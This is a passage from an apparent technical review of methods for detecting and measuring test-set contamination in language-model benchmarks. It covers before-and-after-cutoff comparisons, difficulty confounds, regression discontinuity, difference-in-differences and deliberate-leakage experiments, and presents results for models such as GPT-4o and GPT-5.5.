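The dashes mark effects that can't be estimated because neither model solved any Project Euler problems from after the cutoff. On Codeforces, the GitHub effect was small. One more unit of GitHub presence would raise a 50% pass rate to about 51%. On Project Euler, it would raise GPT-4's pass rate from 50% to about 60%.

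GitHub presence helps because we cannot tell contamination from harder problems by date alone. If Codeforces had set harder problems from late 2021 onwards, scores would have fallen at the cutoff even if neither model had ever seen a Codeforces problem. But harder new problems cannot explain why, among older problems of similar difficulty, GPT-4 did better on those with more copies on GitHub.

GPT-4 did better on widely posted problems only when they dated from before the cutoff. If people simply posted more solutions to problems that are easier in some way the difficulty rating misses, GPT-4 should have done better on the later ones too. The 95% confidence interval for the later problems is 0.986 to 1.014, which excludes the earlier value of 1.045. The contrast is less clear for GPT-3.5, whose later interval (0.998 to 1.030) includes its earlier value of 1.025.

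Some doubt remains about GPT-4 as well. Roberts and colleagues counted the Codeforces mentions in July 2023, when the newest problems had been online for only weeks. The counts for those problems may therefore be a poor measure of popularity, and this alone could weaken their link with the pass rate. The team also tried to test memory more directly by asking the models for each problem's title, given only its number, but GitHub presence made no difference to their success. When asked for a problem's topic tags, the models did worse on problems with more copies, possibly because people who repost a problem leave the tags out. Contamination is still the best explanation for GPT-4's results on Codeforces, but the evidence comes more from the GitHub pattern than from the decline in scores on newer problems.

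### Benchmarks with a date on every problem

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark built for comparisons of this kind. It contains 511 problems from contests held on AtCoder (267), LeetCode (235) and Codeforces (9) between May 2023 and May 2024. Every problem carries its contest date, so a user can see a model's score for any period. The score is the share of a model's programs that pass all of a problem's tests, averaged over ten attempts.

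Three models did noticeably worse on later problems. The base version of DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter coding model scored about 60% on LeetCode problems from May 2023 but about 0% on those from September, when DeepSeek released the model. GPT-4o's scores dropped on LeetCode problems starting in November 2023, around its training cutoff. Codestral, a coding model from Mistral, scored 36.5% on problems up to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones.

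Harder problems are an unlikely explanation for the DeepSeek result. GPT-4 Turbo had a cutoff of April 2023, so all the problems were new to it, and its scores varied little from month to month. If LeetCode had suddenly become much harder that autumn, those scores should have fallen too. DeepSeek's developers also acknowledged that LeetCode problems might be in the training data. Codestral's drop is much smaller and could be partly chance.

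The declines appeared mainly on LeetCode, while scores on AtCoder stayed fairly stable. A model may have trained on one site's problems but not another's, so an auditor should compare scores on older and newer problems within each site. Pooling the sites would have made the LeetCode decline look smaller.

LiveAoPSBench, a mathematics benchmark, dates its questions by forum posts. In *Leveraging Online Olympiad-Level Math Problems for LLMs Training and Contamination-Resistant Evaluation*, Mahdavi, Li and colleagues (2025) started from more than a million discussions on the Art of Problem Solving forum. They used language models to pick out the mathematical questions, extract the answers users had posted and rewrite those answers step by step. They kept a question only if rewrites by two different models gave the same final answer, and removed questions that shared eight consecutive words with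 common training sets.

All 17 models tested scored lower on about 3,800 questions from 2024 than on about 5,200 from 2023. The paper reports drops of 4% to 24% relative to each model's 2023 score. In percentage points, the drops range from 1.2 to 3.9. Llama 3.2 1B has the largest relative drop, 23.6%, but its score fell by only 1.5 percentage points, from 6.32% to 4.83%.

All 17 models scored lower on the 2024 questions, but they all answered the same questions, so every score would also have dropped if those questions were slightly harder. The study has no separate measure of difficulty to rule this out. A forum post's date also shows only that a problem existed by then, since students often post old problems.

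### Using students to measure difficulty

*MathArena* (2025) accounts for differences in difficulty by comparing models with human contestants. It tests models on mathematics contests soon after they take place, and its first version covered 149 problems from five 2025 contests. It looked for contamination in AIME 2024 by comparing each model's scores on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025.

Suppose a student needed 40% to be in the top 5% on AIME 2025 but 50% on AIME 2024, because the 2024 contest was easier. A model that scores 40% on AIME 2025 should then score about 50% on AIME 2024. If it scores 65%, the difference in difficulty doesn't explain the other 15 points.

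On AIME 2024, most models scored 10% to 20% above the level that the human results predicted, and QwQ-32B-Preview scored almost 60% above it. The excess was much smaller on HMMT, a less prominent contest run by university students, which is consistent with fewer copies of its problems having reached the training data.

This is better evidence than an unadjusted decline, but it assumes that a contest that is harder for students is harder for models by the same amount. A long calculation may take a student ten minutes but a model almost no time. Developers may also have used AIME 2024 scores to choose between versions of a model, which favours versions that happen to do well on those 30 problems. *MathArena* counts this selection as contamination, although it adds no test problems to the training data. Even the newer contest may have been partly contaminated, because problems closely resembling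 eight of the AIME 2025 problems were already online.

### Newer models and the missing break

More recent checks have tended not to find a sharp drop. *InteractBench* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) contains 322 contest problems in which part of the input is hidden and the program has to ask for it using a limited number of queries. None of the six model configurations tested by problem year, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, showed a sudden break in scores.

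However, their method would have made a break look smaller than it was, because for each year they averaged the scores on all problems from that year *or later*. For example, a model might solve 60% of the problems from each year between 2020 and 2024 but only 40% of those from 2025. With the same number of problems in every year, its average would be 57% from 2020 onward, 53% from 2023 onward, 50% from 2024 onward and 40% for 2025. The 20-point drop would appear as a gradual decline followed by a 10-point drop. Separate averages for each year would be more informative, though they would be based on fewer problems.

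*LongSocialBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand long online discussions, also found no systematic advantage for older material. But its old discussions came from Stack Exchange and its new ones from Hacker News, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the date from that of the website. The paper acknowledges that it cannot rule out contamination.

A strong model may also show no decline because it can solve most of the problems whether or not it has seen them. *BenchChecker* (2026) estimated how much removing contaminated items changes scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. The change was 42.5% for models released in 2023 and 5.2% for those released in 2025. For one group of easier bugs, the change shrank almost to zero. So contamination can affect scores less even if it is no less common. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that test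 sets have recently appeared even in the training data of base models, which have had no post-training.

A dated benchmark also becomes outdated once models' training cutoffs pass its newest problems. According to systems-analysis.ru, a technical wiki, the latest public release of LiveCodeBench as of July 2026 had 1,055 problems, the newest from April 2025. GPT-6 Astra's stated cutoff is a year later, so there are no later problems to test it on. Even for older models, there are often few problems from after the cutoff. *CurveShift* (2026) paired dozens of models with LiveCodeBench problems and found that the problem was newer than the model in only about 15% of the pairs. The testing company Vals AI now lists its LiveCodeBench evaluation as archived.

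MathArena has retired its contests because models could solve nearly every problem and because of concerns about contamination. Of the replacements described in *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), the closest is ArXivMath, which uses questions with definite answers drawn from recent research papers. A new edition normally comes out each month and stays in use for three months, and models have no internet access during testing. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that scores on editions from before and after a model's release are "almost always very consistent", and interprets this as a sign that the protocol limits contamination.

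That may be right, but a language model writes the ArXivMath questions, and there is evidence that questions written this way can hide a decline.

### The same papers, two kinds of question

Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) examined in *Test of Time* whether a decline in scores after a model's training cutoff depends on how the questions are written. They downloaded 20,277 mathematics and physics papers posted on arXiv between May 2023 and June 2025. They then used OpenAI's o4-mini to turn theorems from some of these papers into questions that have a single answer and take more than five steps to solve. After automatic filtering and a human check, 1,643 questions from 1,098 papers remained, spread roughly evenly over the 26 months.

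Eight models from four developers answered the questions without web access. Their cutoffs ranged from October 2023 to January 2025, so no single unusual month could coincide with every model's cutoff.

| Model | Cutoff | Mathematics: change after cutoff (points) | Physics: change after cutoff (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | October 2023 | +2.2 | +1.6 |
| o3-mini | October 2023 | −3.5 | +4.9 |
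| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | −5.2 | +0.4 |
| o4-mini | June 2024 | +1.6 | +3.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | July 2024 | +2.8 | +4.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | August 2024 | +1.5 | +5.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | August 2024 | +4.1 | +2.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | +3.1 | +5.9 |

Two models' scores fell in mathematics, but across all 16 results scores rose by an average of 2.19 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.61 to 3.78. That interval treats the 16 results as independent. Since all the models answered the same questions, a gradual shift towards easier papers would have raised most of their scores at once. Zhang and colleagues suggest this possibility, noting that the growing number of papers on arXiv may include more trivial ones.

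They then made fill-in-the-blank questions by removing five meaningful terms from each paper's abstract. For a paper on random processes, a model had to restore terms such as the kind of process the paper deals with. The question that o4-mini had written from the same paper asked for an explicit bound on how far along a steadily rising or falling sequence one must go to find a stretch where it barely changes. Someone who remembers the abstract can fill in the blanks without being able to work out the bound.

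For 400 of the papers, three models completed these blanks, and another language model judged the answers. All three did slightly worse on papers from after their cutoffs. Gemini 2.0 Flash's score fell by 2.3 points, Llama 4 Scout's by 1.5 and o4-mini's by 0.7. Scores on two measures of word overlap also fell, except that Llama 4 Scout's rose by half a point on one of them. With about 2,000 blanks, differences this small could be due to chance. Three other models had larger declines on papers from RealMath, an earlier benchmark built in a similar way. GPT-4o-mini's score fell by 3.8 points, Llama 3.1 405B's by 5.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 3.5.

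A model can do worse at filling in blanks in newer abstracts even if it didn't memorize the older ones, because new terms and topics are harder to guess when they became common after its training ended. *AntiLeakBench* (2024), which tests models on recently changed facts, found that some models' scores fall even before their training cutoff, probably because their training data includes little text from the last months before it.

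### Rewriting the old problems

Zhang and colleagues next had o4-mini rewrite 400 LiveCodeBench problems from May 2023 to March 2024, changing names, stories and test values but keeping the algorithm that solves each one. In one of their illustrations, finding two numbers in an array that add up to a target becomes finding two weights with a given total. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had both shown a decline on the original problems, but showed no clear decline on the rewritten ones.

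Zhang and colleagues conclude that a post-cutoff decline is a fragile signal, since lightly rewriting the problems can remove it. But the same result can be read as evidence of contamination in the original LiveCodeBench. If the newer problems were simply harder, they should have stayed harder after a rewrite that preserved the algorithm. A model that had memorised the original wording would instead lose its advantage on the older problems. When Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately contaminated models, rewording the problems likewise removed the gain from contamination.

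In *AlgoBench* (2026), GPT-4o solved 82.4% of the programming problems published in 2020 but 63.8% of those from 2024. On altered versions of the same problems, it solved about 44% and 41%, so the gap shrank from 18.6 points to about 3. That would be surprising if the newer problems were just more difficult. However, the altered problems are harder in both years, and a low score has less room to fall.

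The pattern sometimes persisted after rewording. Zhang and colleagues also wrote multiple-choice questions about dated events from Wikipedia, then had o4-mini reword the questions without changing the options. GPT-4's decline of 1.04 points became a rise of 2.81, and GPT-3.5-turbo's decline shrank from 2.65 points to 0.62. GPT-4o-mini's decline went from 7.59 points to 4.99, about two thirds of its original size. One would expect some decline to remain here, because rewording a question about an event does not give a model information missing from its training data.

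### Tracing a question back to its source

To investigate what causes these differences, Zhang and colleagues used OLMo2-7B-Instruct, a model whose training data is public. They chose 40 arXiv papers that they knew were in that data and made one question of each kind from every paper.

They then used influence functions to estimate which training documents had most affected the model's answers. These functions approximate how the probability of an answer would change if one training document had counted slightly more during training. Computing this exactly is impractical for a large model, so the team used an approximation and ranked a sample of 10,000 documents that included the 40 papers.

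| Source paper's rank | Fill-in-the-blank questions | Questions written by o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| First | 77.5% (31 of 40) | 17.5% (7 of 40) |
| Among the first three | 100% (40 of 40) | 25% (10 of 40) |

Every question's source paper was in the training data, but for three quarters of the rewritten questions, that paper was not among the three most influential documents. Zhang and colleagues state that the lack of a decline does not rule out contamination. An auditor who tested only rewritten questions could therefore find no decline and wrongly conclude that the model had not seen the source material.

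The comparison is less conclusive about how much the papers *helped*. The fill-in-the-blank questions repeat whole sentences from the abstract, so a strong match with the source is expected. For the rewritten questions, a low rank may mean that the paper contributed little to the answer and so did not inflate the score much, even though it was in the training data. With only 40 papers and one model, the experiment also provides little evidence of how large the difference would be elsewhere.

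### How a harder season causes a false alarm

An invented example shows how much the mix of problems can matter. A contest site sets 100 problems in spring, before a model's cutoff, and 100 in autumn, after it. The model has seen none of them. In both seasons it solves 90% of the easy problems, 50% of the medium ones and 10% of the hard ones, but the autumn organisers prefer difficult problems:

| | Spring | Autumn | Share solved in both seasons |
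|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 60 | 30 | 90% |
| Medium problems | 30 | 40 | 50% |
| Hard problems | 10 | 30 | 10% |
| Model's score | 70% | 50% | |

In spring the model solves 54 + 15 + 1 = 70 problems, and in autumn 27 + 20 + 3 = 50. Its score drops 20 points at its cutoff without any contamination. A standard significance test would not prevent someone from mistaking this drop for contamination. The test gives a probability of about 0.3% that a gap this large would arise by chance. It is right to detect a real difference, but the difference is in how hard the problems were.

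A difference in difficulty can just as easily hide contamination. If the harder questions came in spring and the easier ones in autumn, the model would score 50% in spring and 70% in autumn without contamination. If it had memorised enough spring solutions to gain 20 points, it would score 70% in both seasons, so there would be no decline to reveal the contamination.

Comparing the easy, medium and hard problems separately would reveal both errors, as long as the labels mean the same thing in both seasons, which may not be true on real contest sites. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026), a reanalysis of LiveCodeBench, treats later contests as harder and reports that it did not clearly detect contamination in the models it examined.

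A change of topic can lower a model's scores, just as a change of difficulty can. If a site moves from arithmetic puzzles to geometry, the scores of a model that is weak at geometry will fall even if human contestants find the new problems no harder. The form of the problems can change too. In Roberts and colleagues' Codeforces data, the typical input for a public test case was 18 characters long for problems released before the cutoff and 38 for those released after it. Nobody knows how much this difference affected GPT-4's scores.

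Small samples also make scores noisy. LiveCodeBench's 235 LeetCode problems come to about 18 a month. With 18 problems and a true success rate of 50%, a monthly score can easily be 20 points too high or too low. DeepSeek's fall from about 60% to about 0% is too large to be explained by this noise, but many smaller changes could be. For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 64.2% on ArXivMath's September edition and 45.7% on October's, while GPT-6.1 Sol's score barely changed. Each edition has only about 50 questions, so the choice of questions could account for much of Kimi's fall.

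Asking each question several times reduces the uncertainty in a model's score less than it seems to. *MathArena* gives 95% confidence intervals of about ±3 to 4 points for scores averaged over four contests. These widths are consistent with treating 572 answers as independent, but the contests had only 143 questions, each asked four times. Repeated attempts show how consistently a model answers those questions, but not how well it would do on different ones.

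An auditor needs about 350 items on each side of the cutoff to have an 80% chance of detecting a real decline in scores from 70% to 60% with the usual 5% significance test. The AIME has 30 problems a year, so collecting enough for one side would take almost twelve years.

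## Can the effect of contamination be separated from difficulty and recency?

Even with thousands of dated items, an auditor can mistake a clean model for a contaminated one. Zeyu Zhang and Bradly Stadie demonstrate this in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* with forecasting questions, such as whether a country will enter a recession by the end of a given year. In a backtest, researchers ask a model such questions after the outcomes are known. If the model's training data includes reports of an outcome, the model may recall it instead of forecasting it. Zhang and Stadie call this temporal leakage.

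They collected 1,646 resolved yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark, along with the probability that a human crowd had given before each outcome. They scored each forecast as

s = (c − Y)² − (P − Y)²,

where P is the model's probability of "yes", c is the crowd's, and Y is 1 if the answer turned out to be yes and 0 if not. A positive score means that the model came closer than the crowd. This makes some allowance for difficulty, because the crowd also does worse on hard questions.

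One analysis covered five leading models, using only questions resolved at least 30 days after each model's stated cutoff. It split each model's questions at the median date and compared performance on the two halves. Four of the models (GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5) did significantly better on the older half, by 0.044 to 0.061. The usual before-and-after check would have flagged all four for contamination, even though every outcome came after the models' cutoffs.

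Zhang and Stadie attribute these gaps to the recency effect. A model whose data ends in December has a good basis for forecasting a January vote, but its knowledge is out of date by the following autumn. When they limited all five models to questions from March to July 2026, leaving less time for knowledge to go out of date, the gaps shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017, and none was significant.

This assumes that the stated cutoffs cover all the training data. OpenAI collected some data for GPT-5.5 until February 2026, after the December 2025 cutoff used here. Starting in March also removes the questions that the later data could have leaked, so the shorter comparison can't fully rule out leakage for this model. A change in the kind of questions people asked may also have contributed to the gaps.

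### Why more questions do not help

Let m(x, g) be a model's average loss on questions of difficulty x that resolved g days after its cutoff, with g negative for earlier questions. The loss is the squared error (P − Y)², so lower is better. Zhang and Stadie write it as

m(x, g) = m₀(x, g) − L(x, g).

m₀ is the honest loss, which the model would have if it used only legitimate information. It can vary with difficulty and date, and the recency effect is part of its variation with date. L is the reduction in loss due to leakage. It is zero for questions from after the cutoff, because the model cannot have seen their outcomes, and zero or more for earlier questions. The auditor wants to know the inflation, B, which is the average of L over the questions from before the cutoff.

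Suppose that a model's average loss is 0.15 before its cutoff and 0.20 after it. All three of these explanations fit:

| Explanation | Honest loss before cutoff | Leakage | Observed loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recency only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Leakage only | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Harder old questions and more leakage | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

A million more questions would make the estimate of 0.15 more precise but would not show which row is right. Zhang and Stadie prove that, without further assumptions, B can take any value between 0 and one minus the average observed loss before the cutoff. In this example, the range is 0 to 0.85.

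The top of that range is unrealistic, since always answering 50% gives a loss of 0.25. An auditor who assumes that the model's loss without leakage would be no worse than that can lower the upper limit to 0.10. But this assumption isn't based on the scores, and the remaining range still includes both no leakage and twice the observed gap.

The theorem also applies to models that show no decline, such as most of those in *Test of Time*, because the older questions may be harder, which can hide leakage.

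### Looking for a jump at the cutoff

Knowledge goes stale gradually, but leakage should stop at the cutoff. Regression discontinuity, a method that economists use to study the effects of sharp thresholds, exploits this difference. The auditor estimates the loss just before and just after the cutoff, allowing for a gradual trend on each side. The jump is

J = m just after − m just before = L just before.

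For example, a model's loss might rise gradually from 0.14 in January to 0.16 at the end of June, then start July at 0.21. With a cutoff of 30 June, the estimated leakage is 0.05, which excludes the earlier rise of 0.02.

The method assumes that the loss without contamination would not jump at the cutoff. This fails if, for example, a contest site starts setting harder problems in the same month. An uncertain cutoff also blurs the jump. For forecasting questions, two other effects can make the jump too small. Polls may make an election result nearly certain before the cutoff even though the votes are counted after it, which helps the model on a question classed as clean. A crawler also has little time to collect reports of events just before the cutoff, so there may be less leakage for those events.

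A jump in scores at the cutoff measures leakage only for items dated near it. To correct the scores on older items, the auditor has to extend the post-cutoff trend back in time, and the estimate can depend heavily on the curve chosen. When Zhang and Stadie tried this with a version of GPT-4o on programming problems, the estimated inflation ranged from −0.105 to +0.172.

### Subtracting the change in another model

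Difference-in-differences compares the target model with a control, a second model that has not seen any of the answers. The decline in the control's score shows how much harder the later items were and how much knowledge went stale. Subtracting it leaves the inflation:

B = target's decline − control's decline.

In this invented example, the target's cutoff divides the items into two groups, and both controls' training data ended before either group appeared.

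| | Before target's cutoff | After | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 72% | 54% | 18 points |
| Well-matched control | 60% | 48% | 12 points |
| Weak control | 27% | 25% | 2 points |

With the well-matched control, the estimated inflation is 18 − 12 = 6 points, and the target's corrected score on the older items is 66%. The weak control gives an estimate of 16 points and a corrected score of 56%. The weak model fails most items from either period, so its score can't fall much when the items get harder. The calculation then wrongly attributes to contamination the decline that harder items caused in the target's score.

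The two models' scores can differ, but without contamination they must change by the same amount. A control that is too sensitive causes the opposite error. If its score fell by 20 points, the estimate would be −2, which would hide real inflation. Auditors can partly check this assumption by comparing the two models over a later period that is clean for both, or by repeating the calculation at dates when no leakage should start or stop.

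Zhang and Stadie show the problem by deliberately using a poor control. They estimated an inflation of 0.020 for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with GPT-5 as the control, and 0.055 with the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo. Neither estimate was statistically significant, but the second is nearly three times the first.

### Planting leakage on purpose

To test the methods against a known answer, Zhang and Stadie further trained two copies of an open Qwen3.5 base model on about 95 million tokens. The training data for both included news-style documents about forecasting questions that had resolved before a pretend cutoff in April 2026. One copy's documents stated the outcomes and the other's had them removed, so both copies gained recent knowledge but only the first was given the answers.

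The experiment randomly assigned each of 988 questions 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 copies of its documents. One copy reduced the leaked twin's loss by about 0.01 relative to the clean twin, 16 copies by about 0.04 and 64 copies by 0.063. The difference on questions with no copies was −0.003, so the leaked twin had not become a better forecaster in general.

The gains were concentrated on hard questions. At 64 copies, the gain was 0.010 on the easiest fifth and 0.128 on the hardest. Zhang and Stadie had predicted this from a simple model in which leakage pulls the honest forecast H part of the way towards the outcome:

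P = (1 − w)H + wY,

where w is the share of the distance covered. The remaining error is (1 − w) times the honest one. Because the loss squares the error, the saving is

L = b₀ × w(2 − w),

where b₀ = (H − Y)² is the honest loss. Half the signal (w = 0.5) therefore gives 0.5 × 1.5 = 75% of the full gain. For instance, if the honest forecast is 40% and the answer turns out to be yes, the honest loss is 0.36. Moving halfway, to 70%, cuts the loss to 0.09 and so removes three quarters of it.

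Sorting the questions into fifths by difficulty, at both 16 and 64 copies, gave ten groups. The formula's prediction fell within the 95% confidence interval in seven of them. The formula overestimated the gain most on the hardest questions, where the model made less use of the copies in its training data.

They then measured the jump as an outside auditor would. At the pretend cutoff, it was 0.052 in the leaked twin and 0.012 in the clean one. At a false cutoff 120 days earlier, it was −0.014. The method dated the leakage correctly but overstated the gain, which actually averaged 0.024 over the 988 questions.

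Much of the excess arose because the answer to 83% of the planted questions was no, which biased the leaked twin towards "no" on every question. This bias barely affected its loss before the cutoff, but raised it by 0.028 afterwards, when 35.5% of the answers were yes. A jump can therefore include the harm contamination does to later scores as well as the help it gives to earlier ones.

A plain before-and-after comparison would also have correctly identified the leaked twin here, with gaps of 0.053 for the leaked twin and 0.001 for the clean one. The experiment shows that the jump method can detect leakage, but it is a weaker test of whether the method can separate leakage from a large recency effect.

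### Two jumps in LiveCodeBench

Zhang and Stadie next looked for jumps in published LiveCodeBench results. They compared each target model's scores on problems from the 160 days before and after a date with the scores of control models whose cutoffs fell in 2025. The controls may have trained on problems from both sides of the date, but they can still be used to estimate a jump as long as their own contamination does not change at the target's cutoff.

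| Model | Its cutoff | Jump there | Jumps at five other dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | October 2023 | 0.090 | −0.056 to −0.006, none significant |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 0.095 | −0.019 to 0.128, none significant |

A jump of 0.090 means GPT-4o's success rate fell by 9 percentage points more than the controls'. The largest jump at another date, 0.128 for Claude, is too imprecise to mean much because its confidence interval runs from −0.23 to 0.33.

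The evidence is stronger for GPT-4o. Its jump hardly changed when Zhang and Stadie compared easy, medium and hard problems separately, whereas Claude's fell to 0.079 and its interval just included zero. They also tried using an older GPT-4, which could not have seen any of the problems, as a control. The estimates for GPT-4o then rose to between 0.145 and 0.168, but the older model's scores had followed quite a different pattern over time, so it was probably another weak control.

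Four newer models gave no clear detection. GPT-5-Mini and Kimi K2 had jumps close to zero. DeepSeek-V3 had a jump of 0.051 at its July 2024 cutoff, but larger jumps in April and May. GPT-5 had a significantly negative jump of −0.119, because the controls improved more on the later problems than it did. Contamination does not explain a negative jump of that size, so the controls were a poor match for GPT-5. A similar mismatch in the other direction would look like contamination and would be larger than either of the two positive results.

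### Mostly null results on forecasts, and one signal

Zhang and Stadie ran two sets of tests on forecasting questions. The first tested for a jump at each model's own cutoff, using MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7 as controls. The second used difference-in-differences at July 2025, with GPT-5 as the control. The last column gives the smallest effect that each test had an 80% chance of detecting.

| Test | Model | Estimate | Smallest detectable effect |
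|---|---|---|---|
| Own cutoff | DeepSeek-V3.1 | −0.009 | 0.077 |
| | Kimi K2.6 | +0.022 | 0.111 |
| | GPT-5.4 | −0.051 | 0.098 |
| | GPT-5.5 | +0.034 | 0.053 |
| July 2025 | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | +0.020 | 0.098 |
| | Kimi K2.6 | −0.016 | 0.047 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | −0.034 | 0.062 |
| | GLM-4.7 | −0.031 | 0.052 |
| | MiniMax-M3 | 0.000 | 0.046 |

None of the nine estimates is significantly positive, although all five models in the second set had done better on the older questions before the adjustment. This is weak evidence against leakage, because the planted leakage produced a jump of 0.052 and only three of the nine tests could reliably detect an effect that small. The July 2025 test could also miss leakage in Qwen3.5, whose training data probably extends into 2026. If leakage inflated the model's scores equally on questions from before and after July 2025, the subtraction would cancel the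 effect.

A more sensitive comparison did find a drop in GPT-5.5's relative performance at its December 2025 cutoff. ForecastBench keeps the forecasts that models submitted before the outcomes were known, so these forecasts cannot contain leakage. Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.5's backtest with the forecasts kept for two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5-Mini and GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5's advantage over the earlier models dropped by 0.078 at the cutoff, with a confidence interval from 0.057 to 0.124.

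This is consistent with the smaller jump of 0.034 in the table. The controls there had January 2026 cutoffs, and their training data may have included many of the same outcomes. If so, subtracting their scores would also remove part of GPT-5.5's leakage.

They describe the result as "a contamination footprint, not an accusation". It rests on only 60 questions from before the cutoff and assumes that GPT-5.5's genuine advantage did not also jump that month. Comparisons at dates without a cutoff should have shown no jump, but one, in April 2026, showed a significant jump of 0.030. The largest jump in any of these comparisons was 0.048, still below the lower end of GPT-5.5's interval. Leakage is the most likely explanation, but the exact size of its effect is uncertain.

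### Forecasts leak differently from fixed tests

Any report of the outcome, such as a newspaper story, can leak the answer to a forecasting question, even if the question itself is not in the training data. But the outcome can't be reported before it occurs, which justifies setting L to zero for questions whose outcomes occur after the cutoff.

A fixed test leaks through its items, their solutions, or semantic duplicates. Any of these may be older than the benchmark, as with the AIME 2025 problem that was already on Quora. L may then be positive on both sides of the cutoff, and a jump would capture only the difference in L between the two sides. Both methods would therefore tend to underestimate contamination for a test with many reworded old problems.

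Recency matters less for questions whose answers do not change over time. A model's knowledge of number theory will not be out of date after six months, so a change in its mathematics scores that is not caused by contamination is more likely to come from difficulty or topic than from recency.

The 75% rule applies only to squared-error scores, and partial leakage has a different effect on tests that mark answers right or wrong. Suppose a model reproduces a memorised solution with probability w, and otherwise attempts the problem without it and succeeds with probability p₀. Leakage then raises the success rate by w(1 − p₀). If p₀ is 40% and w is 50%, the success rate rises from 40% to 70%, which is half of the possible gain.

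Backtests can also reveal answers without any contamination. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a model asked in 2025 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question already has an answer, it must be no. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset could have been included only because they had resolved early. Fixed tests do not have this weakness, since a mathematics problem has the same answer whenever someone asks it.

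### How much exposure raises a score

The most direct measurements come from pairs of models that differ only in whether their training data included the test. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained such pairs from scratch in *Hubble*, with 1 or 8 billion parameters and on 100 or 500 billion tokens. They trained one model in each pair on ordinary web text and the other on the same text plus various inserted documents, including test items that appeared between 1 and 256 times. They chose the number of copies at random and left some items out.

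Zhang and Stadie calculated the gains for the 8-billion-parameter pair trained on 500 billion tokens, averaged over four multiple-choice benchmarks:

| Copies of each item | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy (points) | 1.1 | 7.5 | 20.7 | 38.0 | 40.3 |

The first two figures are the least certain because the groups of items differed slightly in difficulty. The clean model's accuracy varied by about 5 points between the groups.

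The same number of copies had less effect in a larger body of training text, though even with 100 billion tokens, one copy raised accuracy on three benchmarks. A 1-billion-parameter model had forgotten the inserted texts by the end of training if they appeared only in the first quarter, but it retained more of them if they appeared only in the last quarter than if they were spread throughout.

The gains mostly did not extend to held-back questions. The exposed models did slightly better than the clean ones on only two benchmarks, and they did worse on WinoGrande, a test of what a pronoun refers to. Training on a WinoGrande item in multiple-choice form also did not help with the same item in fill-in-the-blank form. Spiesberger and colleagues found much more spillover from one half of MuSR to the other, but they trained a finished model on a small, concentrated set of puzzles instead of scattering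 copies through pretraining.

*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured exposure during post-training with items that nobody could solve by reasoning. Each of 2,048 programming tasks came with an arbitrary key and four possible values, and a private list determined which value was correct. Without the list, a model had a 25% chance of guessing correctly.

Singh divided the tasks into two halves and trained a separate adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a fixed model, on the answers to each half. The answers appeared in two formats, with 32 repeats of each. Every task had one score from the adapter trained on its answer and one from the other adapter. Comparing the two scores for the same task removes the effect of difficulty without needing dates.

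| Model and language | Not exposed | Exposed | Gain, exact task | Gain, reworded | Gain, names changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.83% | 28.05% | 3.22 | 3.21 | 3.28 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | 7.20 | 7.50 | 2.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.01% | 35.67% | 10.66 | 10.31 | 5.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | 4.26 | 4.09 | 4.51 |

For the last column, Singh renamed the tables, columns or data fields but kept the structure of the task. The gains survived both changes, whereas the models tested by Schaeffer and colleagues lost all their gains when the mathematics problems were reworded. The results probably differ because of what the models had to remember. In *LeakScale*, the key stayed the same in all versions, and a model only had to pick the matching value, whereas a model reciting a solution to a mathematics problem has to keep reproducing it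 correctly for hundreds of tokens.

Singh cautions that this is the effect of a particular post-training recipe, not of test items scattered across the web. There was only one adapter for each half, so the confidence intervals don't include variation between training runs. Adapter strength also differed from row to row, which may explain part of the difference between the gains.

The way a test is run can also change how much contamination inflates scores. Schaeffer and colleagues varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each token. Raising it from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40. A single randomly chosen token can make a model depart from a memorised solution, and this has more chances to happen in a longer solution.

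There is therefore no standard number of points to subtract from a contaminated score. In *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025), deliberate training on test items raised accuracy by 1.9% in one case and by 78.7% in another. Meta's technical report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) measured contamination by runs of eight tokens shared by benchmark items and training data. It found that 52% of Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, was contaminated, with virtually no estimated effect on the score. Estimated contamination and score gain were both high on PIQA and HellaSwag, two tests of common sense. The Llama 3 estimates compare different items within one model, so they are less reliable than Hubble's pairs.

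### Why dropping the leaked items may not be enough

One correction is to remove the contaminated items and average the scores on the rest. This works if contamination is unrelated to difficulty, but it can fail badly if hard items are more likely to leak, perhaps because people discuss them more.

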